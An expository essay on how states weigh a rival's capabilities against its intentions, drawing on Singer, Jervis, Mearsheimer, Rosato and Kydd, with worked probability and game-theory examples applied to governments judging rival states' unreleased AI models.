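# Capabilities versus intentions in how states assess rival AI programs

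## What it means to judge a rival by capabilities or by intentions

Governments try to work out which other states might harm them. They look at evidence of what a rival could do, such as its ships, missiles, factories and laboratories, and evidence of what it plans to do. Scholars of international relations have argued since the early Cold War over which kind of evidence governments rely on and which deserves more weight. The answer affects policy, because a state that only counts weapons will often act differently from one that asks what the weapons are for. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI).

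Suppose a government learns that a rival's leading AI companies no longer release their best models. The public gets older versions, while the newest run only inside the companies and perhaps in a few ministries. When foreign diplomats ask about this, the rival's officials answer that the program is for economic growth. The government's analysts can infer little from either the secrecy or the answer. A company would hold its models back if it were guarding trade secrets, afraid of misuse, or working for the army, and officials would talk about growth in every case. The analysts must decide whether to assess what the hidden models might be able to do or what the rival seems to want with them.

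### Capability, intention and motive

A state's capabilities are what it could do with the means it has or will soon have. Its intentions are what it plans to do with those means, especially whether it plans to change the existing order at others' expense. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who compared British readings of Nazi Germany with American readings of the Soviet Union in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), similarly uses "intentions" for a state's foreign policy plans toward the status quo.

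She sorts adversaries into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like the distribution of power to shift in its favor but does not actively seek the change. It may keep plans ready for a good moment, and it holds back while the likely losses look high. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. Any of the three might hide its best AI models. The opportunistic type is the hardest for analysts to judge, because it behaves like a status quo state as long as expansion would bring heavy losses, and a jump in its capability could make those losses small.

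A motive is the reason behind a plan. Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), divides motives into concern for security and "greed", and Yarhi-Milo distinguishes both from intentions. This matters because a frightened state may plan conquest. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Japan, whose expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War was partly motivated by fear of losing essential supplies in wartime. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise* proposes an even narrower definition of intentions that also excludes aspirations, preferences, goals and grand strategy. The distinction between plan and motive is the useful one for officials, because knowing why a rival wants something gives them some idea of what might change its mind.

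American and Chinese officials were unsure of each other's plans before AI became an issue between them. Yarhi-Milo cites a 2012 Brookings Institution report that placed mutual distrust of long-term intentions at the center of US–China relations. The American ambassador in Beijing said that year that there was a question mark over China's intentions, while Chinese officials described American policy as a ploy to hold back their country's growth.

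Governments misjudged their rivals' capabilities before both world wars, even though capabilities may seem easier to assess than intentions. Jervis (1988) notes in *War and Misperception* that every participant in 1914 expected a short war. Before 1940, few people expected a German armored attack to bring France down, most governments greatly overrated strategic bombing, and the British thought the German economy far more fragile than it was. The historian Ernest May argued that governments before 1914 had read their rivals' intentions more accurately than their capabilities. Jervis doubts that they read intentions very well either, and he thinks that in the 1930s governments judged Hitler's intentions less accurately than German strength.

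A rival's total resources are also a rough guide at best to the threat it poses, which depends on its ability to attack. According to a 2012 account of security-seeking and greedy states from George Washington University, distance or a capable nuclear force lets a weaker state defend itself against a stronger one.

### Singer's formula

Defense analysts have long combined the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the habit to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer on disarmament. Singer's version runs:

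Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Every term in the formula is an estimate, and the product is a perception that may be wrong. Greenhough notes that the formula resembles a standard way of rating risk, which multiplies an event's probability by its impact. In this comparison, intent corresponds to probability and capability to impact.

The formula gives a threat of zero if either capability or intent is zero. For example, if capability runs from 0 to 10 and intent from 0 to 1, a very strong state with no hostile plans scores 8 × 0 = 0, and a very hostile state with no capability scores 0 × 0.9 = 0. Britain and France came close to the first case in the 1930s. According to Jervis, after Hitler rose to power each felt safer when the other added to its arms. The Cold War ended in a similar way, according to Greenhough. Singer had proposed reducing capability by handing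 weapons over to the United Nations, but the perceived threat fell when the Soviet Union collapsed and its hostile intent disappeared.

When a rival's capability or intent is unknown rather than zero, the threat remains, but analysts can't tell how large it is. If they can't say whether the same strong state's intent is 0.1 or 0.9, the threat lies somewhere between 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, a ninefold range. If capability is also uncertain, say anywhere from 2 to 10, the range runs from 0.2 to 9, and the highest figure is 45 times the lowest.

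A government needs some estimate of a rival's intent before it can act. Planners who make a worst-case assumption, planning as if a rival will use its capability to do the most harm it can, set that estimate to its highest value. If they do so for every rival, intent becomes a constant and the ranking of threats depends on capability alone. In Singer's terms, this is judging by capabilities. Judging by intentions means letting the estimate of intent vary from one rival to the next and accepting that some estimates will be wrong.

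Multiplying capability by intent also treats the two as independent, but greater capability can change a rival's intent. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for an MIT course on American foreign policy, warns against concessions that add to a rival's power because the rival may widen its aims once it can take more. A government's own precautions can also make a rival's intentions more hostile, and the formula has no term for that effect.

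### The security dilemma and two opposite errors

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows worries only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, stop any trade and cut off any colony. German leaders could see that their own colonies and trade were at Britain's mercy, whatever Britain intended. No higher authority enforces promises between states, and no government can bind its successors, so states have some reason to take precautions even against a rival that is friendly today.

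As an example of this reasoning within a government, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903, written when Britain and Russia were both considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel and both would have wasted a good deal of money. He therefore recommended building. He left out the case in which neither built, which would have kept both countries as safe as before and saved them the money. He also called Britain's railway defensive and Russia's offensive, though both would be in the same region.

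A state can misjudge a rival's intentions in two ways, and Jervis built a model of conflict around each. In the first, a state mistakes an aggressor for a reasonable neighbor with limited grievances and makes concessions. The aggressor takes the concessions as weakness, asks for more, and does not believe later warnings. Jervis calls this the World War II model; the MIT handout calls it the deterrence model, after its remedy. In the second, a state mistakes a frightened neighbor for an aggressor and threatens it. The neighbor arms in response, the first state treats the new arms as proof of aggression, and two countries with modest differences move toward war. Jervis calls this the spiral model. He observed in 1988 that supporters of the two models mostly disagree about the rival's intentions. Which model seems obvious to someone depends on whether they think the rival is aggressive or frightened.

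Britain and France responded to Germany in opposite ways between the wars. France wanted a great deal of security after 1918, so it kept a larger army and reacted quickly to German assertiveness. Jervis thinks this may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. The British had concluded from the First World War that insecurity causes wars, so they assumed that Hitler wanted to correct a few legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy would have worked well with a Germany satisfied with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe."

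He admits that the historical labels fit loosely. He believes Britain and France would still have gone to war with Hitler if they had understood him, but earlier and on better terms. Historians also cannot settle whether Britain misread Germany before 1914.

A state can't avoid the second error by assuming the worst. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, once explained the senator's reasoning about the Soviet Union. If the Russians were aggressive, America would need the extra arms, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. This reasoning ignores how the arms would affect the Soviet view of American intentions. American leaders also misjudged how their actions looked to China during the Korean War in 1950. As American troops moved toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend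 itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders took this as evidence of its unremitting hostility.

On balance, Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders like to think well of their own conduct, so they miss how it looks from abroad. Threats are also more dramatic than restraint. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, for example, left little impression in Washington. His claim deserves some caution because, as he says himself, scholars in his field study wars far more than quiet relationships.

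The MIT handout lists conditions that should decide whether a state is firm or conciliatory toward a rival. Some concern the rival's intentions: whether it is an aggressor, whether it sees itself as one, and whether it believes its own claims are legitimate. Others concern its capabilities: how strong it is, and whether getting what it demands would make it stronger. Choosing a policy therefore takes both kinds of evidence, even for someone who has already picked a side in the theoretical debate.

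### What states do, what they should do, and what they can know

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from mixing up separate questions. One is what evidence states use to judge rivals, which researchers can study through archives and interviews. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports to find out which indicators leaders and agencies used, and she expressly set aside whether they had read their adversaries correctly. Another is what evidence states should use, which requires reasoning about choice under uncertainty. Glaser's theory addresses this question by working out a state's best strategy from its motives, its material position and its information about the adversary.

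Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, and part of the dispute concerns costly signals, actions that would burden a hostile state more than a peaceful one. Jervis partly anticipated Rosato's position in 1988, when he wrote that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even after the event and with every record open.

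Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Presidents may trust their impressions from summit meetings without being wise to do so. And even if Rosato is right that nobody can read intentions reliably, a government still has to decide what to assume about a rival's intentions, which depends on how much it would lose by guessing wrong in each direction.

Jervis compares Britain and Austria in the years after Napoleon's defeat. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's plans were clear and still stop it in time, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. Even if the two governments had agreed on every fact about a third state and on how little they knew of its plans, Austria would still have had reason to react sooner.

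AI makes both of Singer's terms, capability and intent, harder to estimate. A photograph can reveal a half-built warship, but an unreleased model is a file on a server, and even its developers learn what it can do only by testing it. The same model may be able to write accounting software and find weaknesses in a foreign power grid. A rival's statement that it wants AI for economic growth reveals little about its intent, since a hostile state could say this as easily as a peaceful one. The rival's leaders may also have no settled plan for abilities that no state has had before, in which case there is no intention yet for an intelligence service to discover.

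Whether a government can safely wait for better evidence depends on how quickly and visibly a rival could gain an advantage in AI. If the advantage would build up slowly and in view, most states are in roughly the same position as Britain after 1815. If a rival could gain it within months, inside buildings no outsider can enter, they are closer to Austria's position.

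## The case for judging by capabilities because intentions cannot be known

Some scholars think that every great power is always in Austria's position. They argue that a government can't find out what a rival plans to do, let alone what it will plan in ten years, so it should watch what the rival could do and prepare for that. The political scientist John Mearsheimer gave this argument its best-known form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Rosato has since defended the premise it most depends on, that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions.

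### From uncertainty to fear

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, a chapter he added to *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* in 2014, Mearsheimer bases his theory of offensive realism on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some means of attacking others, no state can be certain what another intends, states care about survival more than anything else, and they are reasonably good at working out how to survive. He does not assume that any particular state is aggressive.

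Mearsheimer then argues that a state with a well-armed neighbor can't rule out an attack, now or later. If one comes, the state has nobody to call for help, which he calls the "9-1-1" problem, after the American emergency number. It therefore has to protect itself, and it is safest when it is much stronger than any potential attacker. So it tries to gain power at others' expense and to stop them from gaining any. Its best position is to dominate its own region while no other state dominates its own. Mearsheimer thinks that oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world, and that the United States is the only modern state to have dominated its region.

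This chain of reasoning depends mainly on uncertainty about intentions. Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist of the previous generation, believed he could explain why states compete by assuming only that no authority stands above them and that they want to survive. In an interview printed as *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer objected that states that want nothing except survival have no reason to fear each other. He cited Randall Schweller's remark that security would mean nothing in a world that had never known crime. On his view, states have reason to fear each other only if there is some chance that one of them is a criminal. He told his interviewers that they would deal his own theory "a mortal blow" if they could show that states can communicate their intentions.

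He also thinks capabilities are much easier to judge, because they are largely objects that an observer can see and count. Intentions are inside leaders' heads, and nobody knows who will lead a country in five or ten years. He says China's neighbors therefore mainly watch its economy and armed forces.

Other realists give intentions more weight. Stephen Walt argues that states form alliances against threats rather than against power, and that how threatening a state seems depends on its perceived intentions as well as its power and distance. An MIT summary of his work gives the example of Britain in 1939, which saw Nazi Germany as very threatening and the United States as a possible ally. If Britain had judged by power alone, it would have ranked the United States near the top of its list of dangers.

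Mearsheimer's contrast between weapons, which can be counted, and plans, which cannot be seen, holds less well for AI because unreleased models are also hidden. A government that judges a rival by its capabilities because they seem easier to see may still be guessing.

### Why Rosato distrusts every clue

Mearsheimer assumes that intentions are uncertain, while Rosato tries to show that they are. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 brief published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Rosato gives a short version of his argument and defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he claims that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, a view he calls "intentions pessimism".

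Rosato first argues that outsiders cannot know a state's intentions directly. Only a few people in any government know its plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed. He thinks this is as true of the United States as of closed states. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect clues, which he rejects one by one.

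One such clue is a state's goals, because it might seem safe to assume that a rival that wants only security will leave others alone. Rosato answers that goals are hard to establish, since historians with the archives open still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination in Europe. He adds that knowing the goal would not help much, because a state may decide to eliminate its rivals to make itself secure. Japan's expansion, which Jervis attributed partly to fear, fits this argument. By the same reasoning, though, a state that wants domination may decide that attacking is too dangerous.

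A state might also show that it is peaceful by cutting its forces or buying mainly defensive weapons. Rosato replies that great powers have rarely made deep cuts, because cuts may leave them exposed and make them look irresolute. Governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Great powers also have many missions, so they need a mixture of weapons whatever they intend. Glaser and Andrew Kydd dispute this part of his case in particular. Rosato's evidence shows that states seldom send such signals, but not that a signal would be uninformative if a state did send one.

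Rosato thinks institutions reveal even less about intentions. The Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations, he says, neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against rule-breakers. He overstates this, since the United Nations Charter does commit members to refrain from threatening or using force against one another. But the Charter also permits self-defense, and it gives the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto, so the council can't punish any of them against its will. Because a great power gives up little by joining, outsiders learn little about its intentions from its membership. He adds that great powers have often broken their commitments on force anyway.

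Finally, a government might look at what a rival has done before. Rosato accepts that past behavior would be a good guide if the same leader, with the same goals, faced the same conditions at home and abroad. He thinks this almost never happens because politics is always changing. This standard is demanding because a government learns something from a rival's record even when conditions have changed a little. Insurers, for example, set prices using the records of drivers whose circumstances change every year.

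States also have reasons to mislead. A government planning an attack may act friendly so that its victim relaxes, and a peaceful government may act tough to discourage attackers. Rosato thinks all states follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal their strengths and plans until they are ready, and that because they all know this, they discount what they see of one another.

Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would go out of date. New leaders take office, and existing leaders change their minds when the balance of power shifts, alliances change, or a new technology appears. AI could plausibly lead them to change their plans even if they had been honest about their earlier ones. The possibility of such changes is the hardest part of Rosato's case to answer, because precautions take years to build and have to allow for future leaders who are not yet known.

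In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the book, Rosato also rejects the reply that several weak clues can add up to a strong one. The reply holds if the clues are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, then finds five separate signs, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one. The odds of peace rise from even to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. But a hostile government trying to look peaceful would arrange all five signs together, so they would be little stronger as evidence than one. Rosato's argument is strongest against clues that a government can stage, such as speeches and treaties, and weaker against those that many people would have to help fake.

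### Ideology and regime type

Mark Haas and John Owen, two of the four scholars who replied to Rosato in the exchange with Glaser and colleagues, are known for arguing that a state's domestic politics can be a guide to its intentions. Haas has argued from the history of the great powers that leaders feel more threatened by a state the further its ideology is from their own. Owen has argued that liberal states trust states they regard as liberal, because they expect such states to want peace, and distrust the rest.

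Rosato objects that great powers have often threatened or fought states that shared their ideology. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States. He counts all five as liberal great powers. Whether this counts against Owen depends on how people saw Germany at the time. Its emperor appointed the chancellor, and when President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for war in 1917, he described the German government as an autocracy. A defender of Owen can say that Americans did not regard Germany as liberal, so his theory never predicted trust. A good reply from Rosato's side is that leaders may stop calling a country liberal once they have quarreled with it. If so, the label reflects existing hostility and can't be used to predict it.

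Rosato also thinks nationalism is stronger than any ideology that crosses borders. A nationalist government expects other governments to pursue their own interests, whether that leads to peace or war, even if they share its beliefs about how to run a country.

On regime type, he denies that voters hold democratic leaders back from war. Leaders can use their reputation for expertise in foreign affairs, their access to secret information, and their authority over security policy to get the policy they want. He concludes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. This is a weaker reply to Owen than it looks, because Owen's claim concerns how liberal states treat each other, and a country can fight many wars against dictatorships while never fighting another democracy. Most scholars accept that established democracies have very rarely fought one another, though they disagree about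 why.

If Haas and Owen are right that regime and ideology matter, Washington and Beijing have more reason to suspect each other, because the United States is a liberal democracy and the Communist Party governs China alone.

### Four supposed cases of trust

In the book, Rosato tests his theory on periods in which other scholars believe that great powers trusted each other. This is a sensible test, because if he finds deep uncertainty even there, he is probably right about ordinary rivalries. He examines Germany and Russia under Bismarck (1871–90), Britain and the United States during their "great rapprochement" (1895–1906), France and Germany (1919–30), Japan and the United States (1919–30), and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War (1985–90). He concludes that in every case leaders were acutely uncertain about the other side's intentions and that the states competed for security as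 a result.

Rosato examines five episodes between Britain and the United States, including the crisis over Venezuela, the Spanish-American War, the negotiations over a canal across Central America and the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. He finds mistrust in each, and a contest for security in the Western Hemisphere that Britain gave up between 1904 and 1906. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, reports Rosato's explanation that Britain had not come to trust the Americans but lacked the resources to compete with all its adversaries, so it left the contest with the most distant one.

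Even on this account, Britain had to decide which rival it could most safely stop opposing. Distance was one reason to choose the United States. Walt would add that British leaders could also have thought one rival less likely to harm them than another, since they could be uncertain about their rivals without thinking them all equally dangerous.

The end of the Cold War is the most disputed case. In *The End of the Cold War*, Rosato examines the Soviet Union's early unilateral arms control measures, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the announcement of large cuts to conventional forces in Europe, and finds that mistrust persisted throughout. According to Irfan, he also thinks the Soviet Union stopped competing because it no longer had the means. Mearsheimer said much the same in 2006. His interviewers had argued that Mikhail Gorbachev cut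 the forces most useful for a surprise attack, and that Western leaders who at first suspected a trick found this increasingly hard to believe. Mearsheimer answered that the Soviet Union was "an economic and political basket case" that collapsed. But it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1990, which counts against the view that falling capability alone explains why the West relaxed.

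Irfan raises two problems of his own. Because intentions belong to individual minds, he wants a clearer account of how a few leaders' intentions become those of a state. He also asks whether a country that can't afford to compete for security is still a great power. If it isn't, the Soviet Union of the late 1980s would be a poor test of how great powers behave.

A wider problem is that none of the five pairs went to war with each other in the years Rosato studies. He would say that they still competed, and Irfan notes that some of the competition led to crises that threatened war. But the cases are much better evidence that leaders were uncertain than that they assumed the worst, and Yarhi-Milo's archival research found leaders who formed definite views of what their adversaries wanted.

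### Does uncertainty justify assuming the worst?

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer wrote that because intentions are ultimately unknowable, states "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions." Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that this does not follow, because knowing nothing about a rival's plans would support the worst assumption no more than any other. He cites the political scientist Shiping Tang, who regards the worst-case assumption as a sixth premise that Mearsheimer left off his list of five.

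Slenzok also distinguishes the uncertain from the unknowable. Business owners can't be sure what customers will want next year, but many guess well enough to make a profit. Canadians can't be certain that the much stronger United States will not invade, but they know that it won't happen soon. He also finds a contradiction in the theory, since Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational and take one another's preferences into account, which they could not do if preferences were unknowable. Mearsheimer also forecasts that a much stronger China will try to dominate Asia, which is a claim about China's intentions derived from its position.

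The argument also depends on how much worse it is to trust a hostile rival than to guard against a peaceful one. Suppose a government must either guard against a rival or trust it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is hostile, *L* the loss from trusting a hostile rival, and *C* the loss from guarding against a peaceful one. The government should guard when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*). If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, it should guard whenever it puts the chance of hostility above about 5 percent. If *C* is 50, the threshold rises to about 33 percent.

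A government that guards against everyone, whatever the odds, is therefore treating *C* as zero or *L* as infinite. Slenzok thinks Mearsheimer treats *L* as infinite, and that Mearsheimer's theory rests less on uncertainty than on the idea that survival outweighs any amount of anything else.

Mearsheimer's best defense is that even a small chance of conquest justifies guarding against it, because conquest is so terrible and hard to reverse. This is persuasive for a weak state beside a strong one, but much less so for great powers with nuclear weapons, because guarding can itself lead to war. Rosato says in his brief that competition between powers uncertain of each other's intentions sets off spirals that may end in arms races, crises and possibly wars. If he is right, *C* includes some chance of the disaster that guarding is meant to prevent, and a government can't settle the matter by saying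 that survival comes first. Slenzok makes a similar point about bids for regional dominance. Of the five that Mearsheimer discusses, four failed badly (Napoleonic France, Germany twice, and Japan), and the American one succeeded against weak neighbors.

Mearsheimer weighs these drawbacks himself when he gives policy advice. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although he would have preferred an Iraq without nuclear weapons and agreed that nobody can be certain about the future. He told his interviewers that, by his cost-benefit analysis, containing even a nuclear-armed Iraq was far better than preventive war. He thought the same calculation had applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War.

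Officials may resist this kind of calculation because the probabilities are so rough. In *War and Chance*, Friedman describes how foreign policy officials often avoid reasoning about probabilities, and argues that assessments of uncertainty are more valuable than conventional wisdom holds. In the example above, an analyst who could say only that the chance of hostility was between 10 and 25 percent would still know that the government should guard at a cost of 5 and should not at a cost of 50.

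### The forecast for the United States and China

Rosato applies his theory to the United States and China with few reservations. If China completes its rise, he expects each government to be unsure of the other's intentions but well aware of its strength, and determined to improve its own military and diplomatic position in Asia. Each will then react to what the other does. He wrote in 2015 that neither side could do or say much to persuade the other that it was peaceful and would stay so, and that "great power conflict is destiny." By conflict he means intense competition with a possibility of war. He repeated the forecast in his 2021 book.

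Mearsheimer makes a similar forecast and wants the United States to contain China by leading an alliance of China's neighbors. He presents this as an alternative to war and thinks it is compatible with extensive trade. He doubts that China could avoid containment by keeping a low profile, as Deng advised, because its neighbors will see its defensive measures as offensive. *A Realist Foreign Policy for the United States* (Rosato and Schuessler, 2011) recommends that great powers balance against other great powers to be secure while keeping the likelihood of war as low as possible.

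The forecast of competition is better supported than the claim that competition is "destiny." Two governments that are unsure of each other's intentions can still choose how many missiles to build, where to put them and which agreements to sign. Those choices change both the cost of defending against the other side and the chance that it turns hostile. Mearsheimer accepts that adversaries can cooperate, and cites the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow.

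Scholars disagree about how much China's own statements reveal about its intentions. ChinaMed (2026), a research project on China and the Mediterranean, published four letters to *International Security* responding to an article that read those statements as evidence that China's intentions have not changed. One letter argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its clashes with neighbors show that it has acted more often and accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown. That supports watching capabilities closely, even without assuming the worst about what China wants.

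## The case that costly actions reveal intentions

Glaser and Kydd think Rosato dismisses evidence from behavior too quickly. A government can watch what a rival does, though it can't observe the rival's private deliberations. Some actions would hurt a hostile state much more than a peaceful one, so a rival that takes one is less likely to be hostile.

Shoppers trust a ten-year guarantee more than a manufacturer's claim that its refrigerators last, because a firm whose refrigerators broke down would have to pay for thousands of repairs under the guarantee. International relations scholars would call the guarantee a costly signal and the claim cheap talk, which for states means a statement that a hostile state could make as easily as a peaceful one.

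### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send costly signals. They can sink costs by doing something that is expensive now, whatever happens later, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they break their word, such as making a public threat or promise when voters would punish a retreat. Fearon calls that punishment an audience cost.

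Tying hands carries no penalty for an honest leader, who keeps the promise, but a dishonest leader must either keep an insincere promise or accept the penalty. Honest and dishonest leaders both bear sunk costs, but these still carry some information because a state is less willing to pay for preparations it doesn't intend to use.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why tying hands works better for threats than for reassurance. Voters often punish a leader who backs down from a foreign rival, but a hawkish public may not mind if the leader breaks a promise to be accommodating. Experiments have found that audience costs are weaker for such promises than for threats, or absent. Reassurance also has to last for decades, and a leader can't easily bind successors. Kydd has suggested that leaders could tie their hands by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder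 points out that this would restrain them against every other state too, including dangerous ones.

A peaceful state that wants to reassure a rival therefore usually has to give up something it values. It can cut its forces, pass up an easy chance to expand, sign an arms agreement that favors the other side, or do without the most effective offensive weapons. Any of these can leave it more exposed to attack, so it may decide against them.

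### A worked example with inspections

Suppose a government thinks a rival has a 0.5 probability of being peaceful and a 0.5 probability of being hostile. The government proposes that foreign inspectors visit the rival's military sites. Peaceful states accept with a probability of only 0.6, because some have secrets to protect from third countries. Hostile states accept with a probability of 0.1, because inspectors would probably find what they are hiding. These numbers are all invented.

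Among 200 such rivals, 100 of each type, 60 peaceful states and 10 hostile ones would accept. Acceptance therefore raises the probability that a rival is peaceful from 0.5 to 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86. The table gives the same calculation for other responses.

| What the rival does | Probability if peaceful | Probability if hostile | Belief that it is peaceful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts strict inspections | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
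| Refuses strict inspections | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Promises to be peaceful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Accepts inspections it could evade | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The promise leaves the belief that a state is peaceful at 0.5 because both types make it equally often. Accepting inspections is nearly as uninformative if a hostile state can accept them and still cheat. In that case, 60 peaceful states and 50 hostile ones accept, and the belief rises only to 0.55. The inspectors may be as numerous and intrusive as before, but a hostile state now has little reason to keep them out.

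However large its cost, an action can reveal a state's intentions only if it would cost a hostile state more than a peaceful one. A government could spend a tenth of its budget on a monument to peace, but its rivals would learn nothing about its plans if a hostile government would spend the money just as readily. Letting in a dozen inspectors, by contrast, might cost a peaceful state almost nothing but ruin a hostile state's secret weapons program. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if the state spends significant resources that it can't recover. A historian can look for such spending in the archives, but also has to ask whether a hostile government would have minded it more.

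The starting belief also matters. If the government had put the chance that the rival was peaceful at only 0.1, the rival's acceptance of strict inspections would have raised it to 0.4. Two governments can see the same inspections, agree on how to interpret them, and still disagree about whether the rival is probably hostile.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

Kydd's model explains probabilities like those in the example by deriving each type of state's behavior from what it wants. He assumes that peaceful and hostile states lose equally when another state exploits their cooperation, but that only hostile states prefer exploiting a partner to cooperating with it. A hostile state that shows restraint therefore gives up a chance to exploit its partner that a peaceful state would not want.

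Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs:

| Type of state | Both cooperate | It cooperates and the other exploits it | It exploits the other | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Each state knows its own type but not the other's. If they meet only once, a hostile state never cooperates, and a peaceful state cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be peaceful. Two peaceful states that each put the chance at 25 percent are therefore in a simple security dilemma, where both hold back and each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

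Kydd adds an earlier round with smaller stakes. Suppose the first round matters three quarters as much as the second, and both states treat cooperation in the first round as proof of peaceful aims. A peaceful state that cooperates has a 25 percent chance of meeting another peaceful state and gaining 1.5 in the first round and 2 in the second, and a 75 percent chance of meeting a hostile state and losing 0.75. On average it gains 0.31, compared with 0.19 if it holds back. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round in order to exploit its partner in the second gains 0.13 on average, compared with 0.38 if it exploits its partner immediately. Only the peaceful state therefore cooperates in the first round, so each state's choice reveals its intentions.

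The stakes of the first round have to be neither too low nor too high. If the first round matters only a quarter as much as the second, the hostile state does better by pretending to be peaceful, and cooperation no longer reveals intentions. If the first round matters twice as much, the peaceful state finds the risk too great and refuses to cooperate. Offensive realists call this the "Goldilocks problem" and think real conditions are rarely, if ever, right.

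Kydd answers that a suitable level of stakes always exists, however little the two states trust each other, and the payoffs above support this. If the probability *t* that the other state is peaceful is below one half, the two types behave differently whenever the first round's stakes, as a fraction of the second's, are between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). This range narrows as *t* falls, but it exists for any *t* above zero.

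The range does narrow as *t* falls, though. When *t* is 0.25, the first round can matter 50 to 100 percent as much as the second. When *t* is 0.1, the range is only 20 to 25 percent, and officials can't measure what is at stake in an arms agreement that finely. Kydd is right that peaceful states can always reassure each other in principle, but offensive realists have a good practical point about states that deeply distrust each other.

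Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players identified each other best when the stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much weaker than in the model, and pairs of peaceful players often failed to cooperate even under the best conditions. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although Kydd had argued that trust could start at any level. Laboratory players have no intelligence agencies or advisers and much less to lose than a government, so the size of the effect may be different for states. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to costly signals, though less than perfectly rational players would.

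Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, also find that the cost of a signal has to fall within an intermediate band. They model a conflict between groups over several generations. In that band, groups without hostile aims send costly reassurance only after an alarming encounter, and even then only sometimes, so the lack of a signal is weak evidence of hostility. In their model, the messages that prevent unnecessary wars can prolong a stalemate once fighting has started.

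Kydd applies his theory to the end of the Cold War, arguing that Gorbachev won American trust only when he took costly steps such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. Rosato's finding that American mistrust persisted is compatible with this, because a signal can make a government less suspicious without removing its doubts.

### What weapons reveal about aims

An arms build-up changes what a state could do, and it may also show what the state wants if a peaceful state would have been unlikely to build the same weapons. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

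Chamberlain was inferring intentions from evidence about capability. In Singer's formula, the same tanks would raise the estimates of both capability and intent. If hostile states build a certain weapon twice as often as peaceful ones, seeing a rival build it doubles the odds that the rival is hostile, in addition to increasing the damage the rival could do. Glaser's theory relies on this link between weapons and intentions. A state that wants only security can show it by building no more than it needs for defense, because a greedy state could do the same only by giving up its plans.

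The inference depends on distinguishability, or how well an outsider can tell a defensive or civilian program from an offensive one. Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma would almost disappear if defensive and offensive forces looked different and defense was at least as effective as attack. Peaceful states could then recognize each other, and they would have warning of an attack because an aggressor would have to build offensive weapons where others could see them. They could also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

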